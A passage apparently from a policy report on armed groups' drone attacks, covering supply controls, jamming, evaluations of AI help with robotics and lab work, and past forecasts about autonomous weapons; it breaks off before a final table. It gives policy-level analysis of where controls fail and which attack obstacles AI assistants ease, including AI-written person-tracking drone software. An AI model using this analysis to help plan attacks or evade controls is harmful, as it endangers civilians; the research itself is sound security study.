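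Weaker defences partly make up for these difficulties, since an electrical substation or a private house has nothing like the jamming on the Ukrainian front. An attacker loses much of this advantage by choosing a target such as a show at the White House with the president present, which is among the best-protected events in the world.

### Why there are so few attacks

Attacks like Muzzicato's are rare partly because, as Hambling writes, munitions tend to be the hardest part of an attack and skilled bomb-makers are in short supply. He is understandably surprised that such attacks are so rare, given that the world has millions of drone users, and he points out that the pilot may feel safe at a distance and that the drone can film the attack for propaganda. But a drone only solves the problem of delivery. If most attackers want to use explosives, drone bombings will remain about as rare as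 people who can get a working bomb, however good the guidance software becomes.

Many attackers may also prefer other weapons. Guns were part of all three American cases. Muzzicato had ten, Philippi first talked about a shooting, and the White House group allegedly planned to use drones to drive people towards its snipers. A person who already has a rifle needs a drone only for targets that a rifle cannot deal with, and Philippi concluded that substations were such targets. Guns are harder to get in Britain and Belgium, so drones should be more attractive there, but two cases are too few to test this.

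The most important gap in the evidence is people who considered a drone attack and gave up, because they normally never appear in court. Suppose ten people a year get far enough to attack or be arrested. The table gives two invented explanations for that number and shows what would happen under each if better technology halved the number who gave up.

| | Few people are interested | Many people give up |
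|---|---|---|
| People who start | 20 | 1,000 |
| People who give up | 10 | 990 |
| People who get far enough to attack or be arrested | 10 | 10 |
| The same, if half as many gave up | 15 | 505 |

The court records would be identical in both scenarios, but the technology would increase serious plots by half in one and about fiftyfold in the other. The rarity of drone attacks is therefore reassuring only if they are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out.

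The first column is probably closer to reality, although the cases don't prove it. If hundreds of people a year were buying equipment and failing, more of them would come to light through accidents, worried relatives or requests to informants for help. Muzzicato's case also suggests that a crude attack does not require unusual ability. But people who give up before buying anything leave almost no trace, so there could be many of them, and easier technology might affect them most.

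Interest in drones can also change much faster than the skill to use them. A widely publicised drone attack in Europe or America could persuade people to use drones when they would otherwise have chosen a gun or a car. Something similar may have happened among commanders in Colombia.

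## What happens when governments restrict supply or add defences

If operational friction limits what armed groups do with drones, making drones harder to get or use should reduce attacks. Since 2015, governments and manufacturers have arrested suppliers, limited where drones can fly, controlled exports and given armies jammers. They often did several of these at once, during a war, so it is hard to tell which worked.

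Even a clear fall in successful attacks after a government adds defences would not show which step in the strike chain had been the bottleneck. The chance of a successful strike is the product of the chances of success at each step, so a jammer that halves the chance at any one step halves the total. Supply restrictions instead reduce the number of attempts, but only if the group is short of drones. A group with more drones than pilots can lose a shipment and still launch as many attacks. A real cut in supply that leaves the number of attacks unchanged is therefore more informative than a fall in attacks, because it shows that supply was not the bottleneck.

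### The Islamic State, 2015 to 2017

The Islamic State faced nearly every kind of restriction within two years. One came from DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones. Its software could stop drones from flying in places such as airports, and The National's *Drone manufacturer updates software to prevent devices being flown in ISIL territory* reports that DJI added no-fly zones in Iraq and Syria between 24 and 27 February 2017. Two of them covered all of Mosul, where Iraqi forces were on the offensive, according to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017). The table lists this with other events that Rassler records.

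| Date | What changed | Reported drone activity |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | A strike killed the buyer Siful Haque Sujan, and police arrested his associates | No regular bombing yet |
| January 2017 | Fighting for Mosul continued | About one drone a day |
| Late February 2017 | DJI's no-fly zones took effect | Up to 52 flights in one day around Mosul that month |
| Spring 2017 | Fighting for Mosul continued | 60 to more than 100 bombings a month |
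| Summer 2017 | Airstrikes hit drone depots, workshops and pilot schools | In June, a fighter near Raqqa described 15 or 16 bombings a day |
| September 2017 | Police arrested more suppliers on 22 and 23 September | Seven sightings in the month |

DJI's no-fly zones had no obvious effect, since the bombing peaked after they began. There might have been more bombing without them, because the battle was intensifying. But the Islamic State also built its own drones, and a survey found at least 32 types of drone in use in Iraq and Syria. A DJI spokesman told The National that the system "was never intended to enforce laws" or stop deliberate misuse. The system could also ground drones used by aid groups, journalists and friendly forces.

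Hennigan reports in *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* that drone sightings fell to seven in September 2017, from more than 60 earlier in the year. U.S. officials credited airstrikes, which according to Rassler killed eight commanders responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing the drones. But these officials were judging their own campaign, and the Islamic State had by then lost Mosul. A group that is losing a war carries out fewer attacks of every kind, so drone sightings would have fallen even if drones had remained as easy to use. The share of the group's attacks that involved drones would be a better measure of whether they had become harder to use.

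The arrests of September 2017 cannot explain the fall, because they came at the end of it. Police in Spain detained Sujan's brother, who had rebuilt the family's purchasing business there after the first arrests, and police in Bangladesh and Denmark detained 12 more people. *ISIS's use of drones in Syria and Iraq*, by the Israeli research centre ITIC, concludes that the collapse of the Islamic State severely damaged this network but that several others seemed to survive. Arresting buyers may have delayed purchases, but it evidently did not end them.

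The investigations had other benefits. Sujan's network had sent more than $8,000 to a man in Maryland, Mohamed Elshinawy, to carry out an attack in the United States. Federal agents arrested him the day after Sujan's death, and he received 20 years in prison. Sellers could have noticed the network much earlier. On one day in March 2015, it placed 12 identical orders with one company, worth more than $16,000 in total, for delivery to a Turkish town about an hour's drive from Islamic State territory.

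Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that DJI stopped blocking flights over American airports and military bases in January 2025. In principle, removing these limits could show whether they had prevented attacks, but drone attacks in the United States are too rare for a change in their number to mean much. The American cases also suggest that the limits would have stopped few attacks, since Muzzicato's target was a private person and Philippi built his own drone.

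### China's export controls

China is the only country that could restrict the world's supply of drone parts by itself. It introduced controls on high-performance drones and some components on 1 September 2023. Charter97's *China Has Cut Off Drone Supplies To Russia* cites Russian traders who reported shortages soon afterwards. On 1 September 2024, China restricted exports of many more components to Russia and Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Why China's UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine's Negotiating Power*.

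The best-known measure shows a small effect. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, cites Ukrainian data in which China's share of drone-related imports fell from 97 percent in the first year of the war to 89 percent in the first half of 2024. But these data end before the second round of controls began. A share also doesn't measure quantity. If every country's sales to Ukraine had halved, China's share would have stayed the same.

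Prices are better evidence that the controls had some effect. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese drone components had doubled in price and that companies exporting small volumes found licences especially hard to get (cited in DroneXL, 2025). The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, reports that prices tripled overnight and production lines stopped for lack of cheap parts.

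Ukraine still built far more drones. Tollast (2025) reports in *Drones*, a study for the British think tank RUSI, that Ukraine aimed to procure 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, and judges that Chinese restrictions may not threaten its approach in the near term. The controls raised costs for a government at war but did not become the main limit on production. Ukraine has a budget and a large industry to absorb those costs, so its experience may not be a good guide to how the controls would affect a poorer buyer.

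Drone attacks in Colombia rose from one in 2023 to 149 in 2025, by ACLED's count, while China was tightening its export controls. Colombian groups could still get enough drones to expand their attacks rapidly. This does not show that export controls fail against armed groups, since China aimed these controls mainly at Russia and Ukraine.

Controls that make exceptions for civilian use may also miss drones that armed groups fly, such as the agricultural drones that the resistance in Myanmar used for much of its bombing. In Asia Business Daily's *Drone Parts Prices Double*, a trade official says that Chinese customs checks blocked a sale of firefighting drones to Iran and that only agricultural drones could still be exported.

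### Jammers in Myanmar and elsewhere

Myanmar is the clearest example of how an armed group's drone use changed after governments restricted supply and added defences. The resistance's drone operations declined after the army deployed jammers widely, but China restricted drone exports at about the same time, and the price of an agricultural drone roughly doubled.

A rough calculation suggests that jamming hurt the resistance more than prices did. A drone that drops bombs and returns can fly until something destroys it, so its average cost per flight is its price times the chance of losing it. Suppose the resistance used to lose a drone on 5 percent of flights, and jamming raised that to 31 percent, the share of sorties that jamming ended for Jajcay's team in Ukraine.

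| | 5% lost per flight | 31% lost per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Drone costs $3,000 | $150 per flight | $930 per flight |
| Drone costs $6,250 | $313 per flight | $1,938 per flight |

The higher price alone would double the cost of a flight, while jamming alone would multiply it by six. These loss rates are guesses, but jamming would still add more to the cost than the higher price unless it only about doubled the losses. If jamming did add more, a lack of AI guidance may have held the resistance back more than a lack of drones did.

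Attacks can also succeed when defences stop most of the drones. Soldiers at the Colombian oil station brought down 50 armed drones before one got through. If each drone had a 2 percent chance of getting through, attackers who launched 50 would have a 64 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64), compared with 2 percent for someone with a single drone.

Defenders in the Sahel have rarely used counter-drone systems, so there is little evidence there of how well they work. Nigeria has begun training its air force on a drone-detecting radar and has deployed handheld jammers, according to ADF magazine, which is published by the U.S. military's Africa Command. ISWAP has so few recorded drone attacks in Nigeria that any effect will take time to see.

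New defences may also work better at first than they do over time. Lawfare reports that the separatists in northern Mali have already acquired some drones that are less susceptible to jamming. Defenders have to keep paying for improvements, and they usually pay more than the attackers do. The Pentagon launched a $700 million crash programme against small drones at a time when, according to captured files described by Rassler, the Islamic State was spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. The programme was also aimed at other enemies, so the two sums are not directly comparable, but the Islamic State could have doubled its spending more easily than the Pentagon could.

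### Ordinary parts and what controls can still do

The main objection to controls on parts is that most of them have many other uses. Tollast notes that civilian industry competes for the magnets used in drone motors and that drone batteries use the same kind of cells as electric cars. DJI claimed in late 2024 that 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide. Governments are unlikely to take these drones away from farmers just because a few hundred might reach an insurgency.

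Russia's experience supports the objection. *Tracking the components of missiles and UAVs used by Russia in Ukraine* (IISS, 2025) describes a coalition of 39 countries that controls exports to Russia, which faced more than 16,000 restrictions by January 2024. Investigators still consistently found foreign components in the wreckage of Russian missiles and drones. Armed groups need far fewer parts than Russia does, and *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) finds that groups since the Islamic State have experimented with more varied supply chains. *On the Horizon* (Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage, 2025) argues that technological change continues to lower the barriers to using drones at scale.

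Defenders of controls can accept all this and reply that a restriction can be useful even if groups find ways around it, because it can raise their expenses, slow them down or make their activities harder to hide.

Higher prices matter more in larger campaigns. Someone who needs one $500 drone can probably afford to pay double. But Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that training the 18 pilots for the attack at Gao used up about 180 drones. If each drone cost $500, doubling the price would add $90,000 to the cost of that training. Replacing Chinese parts would be even more expensive, since Tollast finds that some substitutes cost up to ten times as much.

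Delay can defeat a plot with a fixed date, like the alleged one against the show at the White House, and a small cell is easier to discover when it has to deal with more sellers. Controls on parts may therefore work against small cells mainly by producing evidence, and against insurgencies mainly by raising costs.

Even modest controls require a government that can enforce them. London Politica's *Drones and the Future of African Warfare* quotes Karen Allen, a researcher at King's College London, who suggests warning systems for large shipments to conflict areas and a registration scheme for smaller drones, like the one for mobile phones. It adds that many African governments may not think these measures worth the money. A register would also have little effect where smugglers cross the border freely.

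### Parts, training and guidance modules

Restricting training may work better than restricting parts when a group is just starting. Experienced instructors are scarcer than motors, and a government can forbid its own soldiers and contractors to teach such groups. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* finds that outside support, territory and technical know-how appear to influence which drones armed groups acquire. This is consistent with how rapidly the separatists in Mali progressed after their foreign course.

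However, governments cannot confiscate skills. After an instructor has trained 18 pilots, arresting the instructor will not stop them from flying or teaching others. Some governments also want the training to happen. Iran and its allies deliberately trained the Houthis. Goxho (2026), in a policy brief for the Egmont Institute in Brussels, writes that Ukrainian specialists are training the rebels in northern Mali to use drones against Russian forces. Ukraine denies supporting illegal armed groups. If Goxho is right, Ukraine, which has more experience to share than any other government, has a motive to share it.

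Controls on AI guidance modules would have prevented few, if any, of the attacks in Colombia and the Sahel, since people appear to have flown nearly all of those drones. Such controls are useful mainly against future attacks. Relatively few companies now sell a finished guidance system, and they can require codes or refuse suspicious customers, which could significantly hinder groups without their own engineers.

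This advantage may not last. Ordinary civilian computers can run the software, as the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia showed, so controls on the hardware would meet the same objection as controls on motors. Software is also free to copy, and a single leak could supply every group that knew how to install it. Makers will therefore have much less influence after somebody publishes a good system that works on common drones.

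### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) says opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a treaty mandate. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but the conference works by consensus, so a majority is not enough to adopt them.

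Even a binding treaty would constrain states much more than insurgents. States sign treaties, pass laws to carry them out and care somewhat about their reputations. Armed groups already have obligations under the laws of war, but the Islamic State ignored them, and a group willing to bomb civilians will not give up autonomous drones because a treaty bans them.

Rules for states could affect armed groups indirectly, because government exports can spread a weapon around the world, as they did with the Kalashnikov. A ban on transferring autonomous weapons could therefore affect these groups more than a ban on using them, but only if the states most likely to supply the weapons agreed to it.

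## Experiments on AI help with physical engineering

Governments can restrict parts and training, but a group without an instructor might ask an AI assistant instead. If the assistant could explain why a drone will not connect to its controls, or shorten the months a beginner needs to learn, AI would reduce operational friction even for drones with no AI on board. Researchers have measured how much AI helps people with harmless tasks, such as programming a robot dog and growing cells in a laboratory. It helped a lot with software and much less with manual work.

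### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic asked eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The organisers randomly divided them into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude, the company's AI model (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). The teams had one day and first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, write a program to steer it, and finally make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

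The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself, although the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to connect, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, gave up on the easiest method too early, and still had no connection at lunchtime. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, so the experiment probably understates how much Claude helped with this step. Ukrainian soldiers faced a similar problem with their early cable drones.

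The team with Claude was slower on some tasks, including writing a steering program and tracking the robot's position. It wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it for side projects. It had nearly solved the position problem, with only the coordinates reversed, when it switched to a method that did not work. The steering program from the team with Claude was easier to use because it showed live video instead of occasional still images. But people on both teams suspected that the team without Claude understood the software better, which could matter when something breaks.

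A comparison of two teams can't establish how large the effect is. Even if Claude had made no difference, the team that had it would have done better about half the time. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have been slower than a team that had never used it.

*Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) reports a larger time saving on software for a real drone. AI wrote all the code for a control station in about two weeks of human time, whereas the researchers' students had spent years writing earlier versions by hand. The researchers already knew what a good control station needed, so a beginner would probably save less time.

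### The same tasks without a team

For the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without AI had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Opus 4.7 took nine minutes and 35 seconds. The best Claude model of August 2025 could not do these tasks alone, because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

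Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot into position and knock the ball towards its starting point, but did not control the ball well enough to get it there. People managed this by hand after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software. In ten months, connecting to unfamiliar hardware went from the hardest part of the day to a few minutes' work, while fine control of a moving object remained difficult.

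### Beginners in a laboratory

A robot dog arrives assembled and working, so programming it requires little manual skill. Laboratory work is a better test of tacit knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of their safety filters switched off. The participants worked without a teacher in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 156 hours over eight weeks.

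The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks in molecular biology. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic improvement, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

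AI seemed to help people get started. The group with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the easiest core task, growing cells without contaminating them, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent without it. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

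People with AI requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. People who used AI more did not do better, and 40 percent of those who had it never showed it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. People may learn manual skills better by watching somebody do a task than by reading an explanation, even a personalised one.

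The trial is also evidence against the view that tacit knowledge is always a high barrier. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells from ordinary websites and videos, although laboratories usually teach this skill in person. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a later analysis which argues that trials like this one understate the risk because such barriers are overstated. For some skills, people may already be able to learn more from the internet than Kempkey and colleagues' argument about tacit knowledge implies.

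AI makes a much bigger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. In a study described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had people without a scientific background write plans for a laboratory procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan. Both studies measured answers and plans, whereas Hong and colleagues found much smaller gains when beginners did the work by hand.

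The laboratory evidence is mixed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that beginners can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. AISI says it aims to publish more of this work. Until it does, it is hard to tell whether its tasks were easier, its models better or its participants more capable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten people. One found no evidence of uplift and the other found a trend in AI's favour, but both were too small to be conclusive.

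Experts predicted the result of the large trial poorly. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records, to predict it. The median forecast was that 27 percent of people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent. They also expected far too many successes without AI, so they had mostly forgotten or never known how hard the work is for a beginner. Drone experts who say anyone could build an attack drone may also be underestimating the difficulty for beginners.

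### From simulation to a real drone

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports that Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tested whether AI models could write software that makes a drone find and follow a particular person in an office. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts, simulated each one, and compared the models' software with software its own staff had written with AI help.

Andon Labs tested 15 AI models. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the staff's software on four of the five parts in at least one of ten attempts, but its average attempt was good enough on only three. Average performance matters more to anyone who cannot test repeatedly, and Andon Labs found that it lags models' best attempts by about six months.

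On a real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the staff's software did. But the model had failed at the remaining part, making an accurate map of the office, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. One weak step undermined the others, as happens in a strike chain.

Bloj (2026), in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus*, reports that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass all five parts. The parts simulate slow flight in one office with few people, so passing them does not show how a drone would perform outdoors, in wind or among crowds.

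Holder, an aerospace engineer, built a separate test of drone-control software and found that Claude models improved on it from about 20 to 60 percent in three months. His test was also entirely simulated, and he thinks the size of the gap to real hardware is unclear. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that smaller models that anyone can download navigate well but often break the rules of the task or fail to stop correctly.

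Holder worries less about AI helping beginners than about AI systems controlling drones directly. He argues that basic flight-control software is not very hard to write, and that a sufficiently motivated person could have written it in 2022. If he is right, a lack of programming knowledge was never what kept determined groups from using autonomous drones, and AI help would save them time but not give them an ability they lacked.

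### What advice can and cannot supply

| Obstacle | Could an AI assistant ease it? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting and configuring equipment | Yes, often greatly | This was Claude's largest advantage with the robot dog |
| Diagnosing faults | Probably | AISI found models up to 90 percent better than experts at laboratory troubleshooting, but a beginner may describe the fault badly |
| Learning time | Partly | Beginners in the laboratory got further with AI but did not complete the core tasks more often |
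| Practice | Very little | Manual skill takes repetition, and crashes use up drones |
| Parts | Very little | Advice does not get a shipment through customs |
| Secrecy | Somewhat | A plotter may need fewer accomplices, but purchases and tests can still attract attention |
| Explosives | No | Advice is not material, and a small cell still has nowhere to test a weapon discreetly |

Large gains in computer work (the first row) may not shorten a project by much. Suppose a group needs 100 hours to get a drone working, 30 of them at a computer. If an AI assistant sped up the computer work 20-fold, the total would fall to about 72 hours, 70 of them physical work. AI does not always save time on computer work, either. In an AISI trial of workplace tasks, including technical drafting, people with AI scored 25 percent higher but did not finish significantly faster.

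For a beginner, however, advice could help as much as guidance software. Perfect guidance at most doubled the chance of success for the hypothetical beginner who rarely got a working drone into the air. Advice that doubled the beginner's chance of getting airborne would help at least as much. Nobody knows whether AI can give such advice, because the experiments began with a working robot or a fully equipped laboratory.

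### From volunteers to armed groups

These experiments were easier in several ways than an armed group's work. Anthropic's participants were professional researchers and engineers with a working robot. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, paid participants for their time, and let them try each task as often as they liked. A small cell has few of these advantages. The laboratory trial also ran without safety filters that would block some of an attacker's questions.

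In other ways the experiments were harder than the task a real group would face. The laboratory participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help or study at home, while a committed group could take longer and give the work to its most skilled member. Anthropic reports that people have already misused AI for conventional weapons development. This shows that they expect AI to help, but not how much it does.

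The two main experiments also tested different people on different tasks. Technical professionals gained a lot on a software problem, and beginners gained little on manual work, so it is unclear whether the people or the tasks explain the different results. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts benefit more because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. If that is true of drone work, AI assistants will help an insurgency with a few engineers more than they help a lone beginner. With an AI assistant, Al-Bared, the engineer in Coventry, might have finished his prototype sooner, but he would still have had to get it to a war zone.

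All these results date quickly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs one of the laboratory trial's organisers, reports that four new leading models came out while the trial ran. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so studies like it will usually describe models that companies have already replaced. By December 2026, most of the models the trial's participants used were at least 16 months old.

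How quickly a result becomes outdated depends on what it measured. A finding that a model cannot connect to a robot may hold for less than a year, but people need hands-on practice whichever model they consult. After learning the trial's result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 percent of beginners with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They had overestimated how much AI would help the first time and may now be overcorrecting, particularly if newer models can watch a beginner work and point out mistakes as they happen.

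## Forecasts of misuse as the obstacles shrink

Virologists and other experts greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed in the laboratory trial, so expert predictions about drones also deserve some suspicion. People have predicted since at least 2015 that terrorists would get autonomous weapons, and the early predictions are now old enough to check.

### The open letter and the film

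In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (July 2015), which more than 34,000 people have signed, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They thought such weapons would be feasible within "years, not decades". They expected that if any major power pressed ahead, an arms race would follow and autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce. They also expected terrorists to get them eventually. The letter's definition excludes remotely piloted drones, so the hundreds of drone attacks in the Sahel and Latin America do not fulfil the prediction.

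The researchers were right about feasibility. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) relays a report that Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in the wreckage of the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. That attack may not have been the first of its kind. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) cites a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry who dates the first such killings to 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Special Newsletter* (Jones, 2021) states that armies had already used these weapons in battle, but names no case. The first use therefore came between six and eleven years after the letter, depending on how much proof one requires.

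The rest of the prediction has only partly come true. Russia and Ukraine mass-produce small drones, but people still pilot most of them, and there is no publicly confirmed case of a non-state group using an autonomous weapon. The letter did not say when terrorists would get such weapons, so this part of the prediction cannot yet be shown to be wrong. Its comparison with the Kalashnikov also suggests that the spread could take time, because the rifle spread around the world only after states had exported it and built factories abroad.

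The film *Slaughterbots* followed in November 2017. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute. In the film, a company sells palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge, and unknown attackers use swarms of them to murder politicians and students. Russell told Crowder (2017) that he wanted to show how autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker can launch any number of them. He guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce something like the film's drones in less than two years.

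Russia and Ukraine have been at war for almost five years, and neither is known to have used anything like these drones. But both armies mainly wanted drones that could damage vehicles and positions kilometres away, so they had little reason to build tiny ones for assassinations. Russell also thought that within a few months a good team could make a single drone find a particular person in a building. Andon Labs' office tests suggest he was about right, since AI models can now write much of the software for a similar task.

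### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied to the film in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He thought the film was effective propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) reprints his list of the film's four assumptions, which he called "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". The right-hand column of the table compares them with events up to December 2026.

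| The film's assumption | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction | They mass-produce small drones, but for use against soldiers, vehicles and infrastructure |
| No effective defence exists | Jamming stops many piloted drones, but guidance software makes it less effective |
| Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists | Some governments supply armed groups deliberately, though not with autonomous drones as far as anyone knows |
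| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | Insurgents have launched more than 20 drones at once, but no small cell has done so |

Later events best support the last assumption. In October 2025, for example, ISWAP attacked Nigerian forces in four places at the same time, and Solano writes that armed drones played a key role. In early 2018, after attackers sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, Scharre himself predicted more attacks of that kind. Resistance groups in Myanmar later used 24 drones at Meiktila, and separatists in Mali used about 25 at Gao.

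Scharre's forecast was more accurate than the film's, probably because he expected armed groups to do more of what they were already doing, while the film's scenario depended on several new developments happening together. A later article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, treated the Islamic State's drones as the start of a process "sure to continue with more advanced forms of AI". Drone attacks continued, but almost entirely with human pilots.

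Russell and Scharre disagreed little about engineering. Scharre wrote in CNAS (2018) that people can agree about what is feasible and still disagree about what will happen, because so much depends on politics and how institutions react. In arguments about operational friction, both sides likewise accept that someone could build the weapon but disagree about what will happen.

### The UN survey of 2021

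The UN's counter-terrorism office and its crime research institute surveyed 27 experts from government, industry, universities and international organisations for a report published in 2021. According to Kempkey and colleagues, 44 percent thought malicious use of AI for terrorist purposes was very likely, and the other 56 percent thought it somewhat likely.

The experts were right, since several people used AI tools to plan attacks in 2025, including the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs. But the question was broad enough to include propaganda, so their agreement provides almost no evidence about drones. The two answers also differed by only three people, 15 to 12.

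### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues make more specific predictions. They ask whether wars other than those between great powers make catastrophic terrorism more harmful as AI improves. They define expected harm as the attempt rate times the success rate times the severity of a successful attack. They consider three ways these factors could increase, and judge how likely each increase is in the near term and as AI advances.

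| Cause | More attempts | More success | More severe attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from conflict zones | Unlikely, now and later | Likely now, highly likely later | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later |
| AI-assisted planning | A realistic possibility now, likely later | A realistic possibility now, likely later | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later |
| AI-enabled coordination between groups | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later | Unlikely now, a realistic possibility later |

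They have moderate confidence in the first two rows and low confidence in the last, because nobody has yet seen AI bring about cooperation between groups that was impossible without it.

"Highly likely" means that Kempkey and colleagues are confident the success rate will rise, but not necessarily by much. An increase from 10 to 11 percent would satisfy the prediction as well as an increase from 10 to 40 percent. The ratings use a scale from British intelligence analysis, on which "a realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50 percent and "unlikely" still means roughly 25 to 35 percent. All the ratings assume that armed groups get access to capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when that will happen.

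Kempkey and colleagues expect skills from conflict zones to make attacks more successful but not more frequent, because they think training improves how well people fight, not how much they want to. This is their least convincing judgment. A group that wants to use drones but cannot fly them makes no drone attacks, so a good instructor could raise its attempt rate from zero. They accept this reasoning for AI-assisted planning, which they expect to enlarge the pool of capable people, and it should apply to human teachers too.

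They are more persuasive about severity. Groups still have to get materials, build a working device and deploy it undetected. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. Groups that depend on local people for recruits and money also have reason to avoid mass killing. Most drone attacks are far from catastrophic, so the ratings are only a rough guide to the attacks common in Colombia or the Sahel.

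### Better attackers or more attackers

A hypothetical example shows why it matters which part of the formula changes. Suppose 20 groups can carry out drone attacks, each group tries twice a year, 10 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes five casualties. In one scenario, better guidance doubles the success rate. In another, technology that is easier to use lets 180 less skilled groups start attempting attacks, but only 3 percent of their attempts succeed.

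| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful attacks | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10% | 4 | 20 |
| Success rate doubles | 40 | 20% | 8 | 40 |
| 180 less skilled groups join | 400 | 3.7% | 14.8 | 74 |

The newcomers increase casualties more than the better guidance does, even though their attacks fail so often that they reduce the average success rate by almost two thirds. Casualties nearly quadruple, but an analyst who tracked only the success rate would think the threat was shrinking.

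The two changes also have different limits. A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so a group that already succeeds half the time can at most double that rate. The number of groups able to try can keep growing until every group that wants to attack can do so. But 180 clumsy groups would also give the police many more chances to make arrests, which the table does not account for.

AI-based terminal guidance would mainly raise an experienced insurgency's success rate, while an AI-enabled drone that a beginner could buy and use without a teacher would mainly increase the number of attackers. The experiments with AI assistants suggest that beginners still struggle with physical work, which makes these experiments better evidence for higher success rates than for more attackers.

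### When the last obstacle falls

Risk may rise very unevenly as obstacles disappear. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack and face three obstacles, each of which stops nine people in ten. The table shows how many could go ahead as technology removed the obstacles one at a time. In the middle column, people who can overcome one obstacle are no more likely than anyone else to overcome another. In the right-hand column, the same 100 people can overcome all three.

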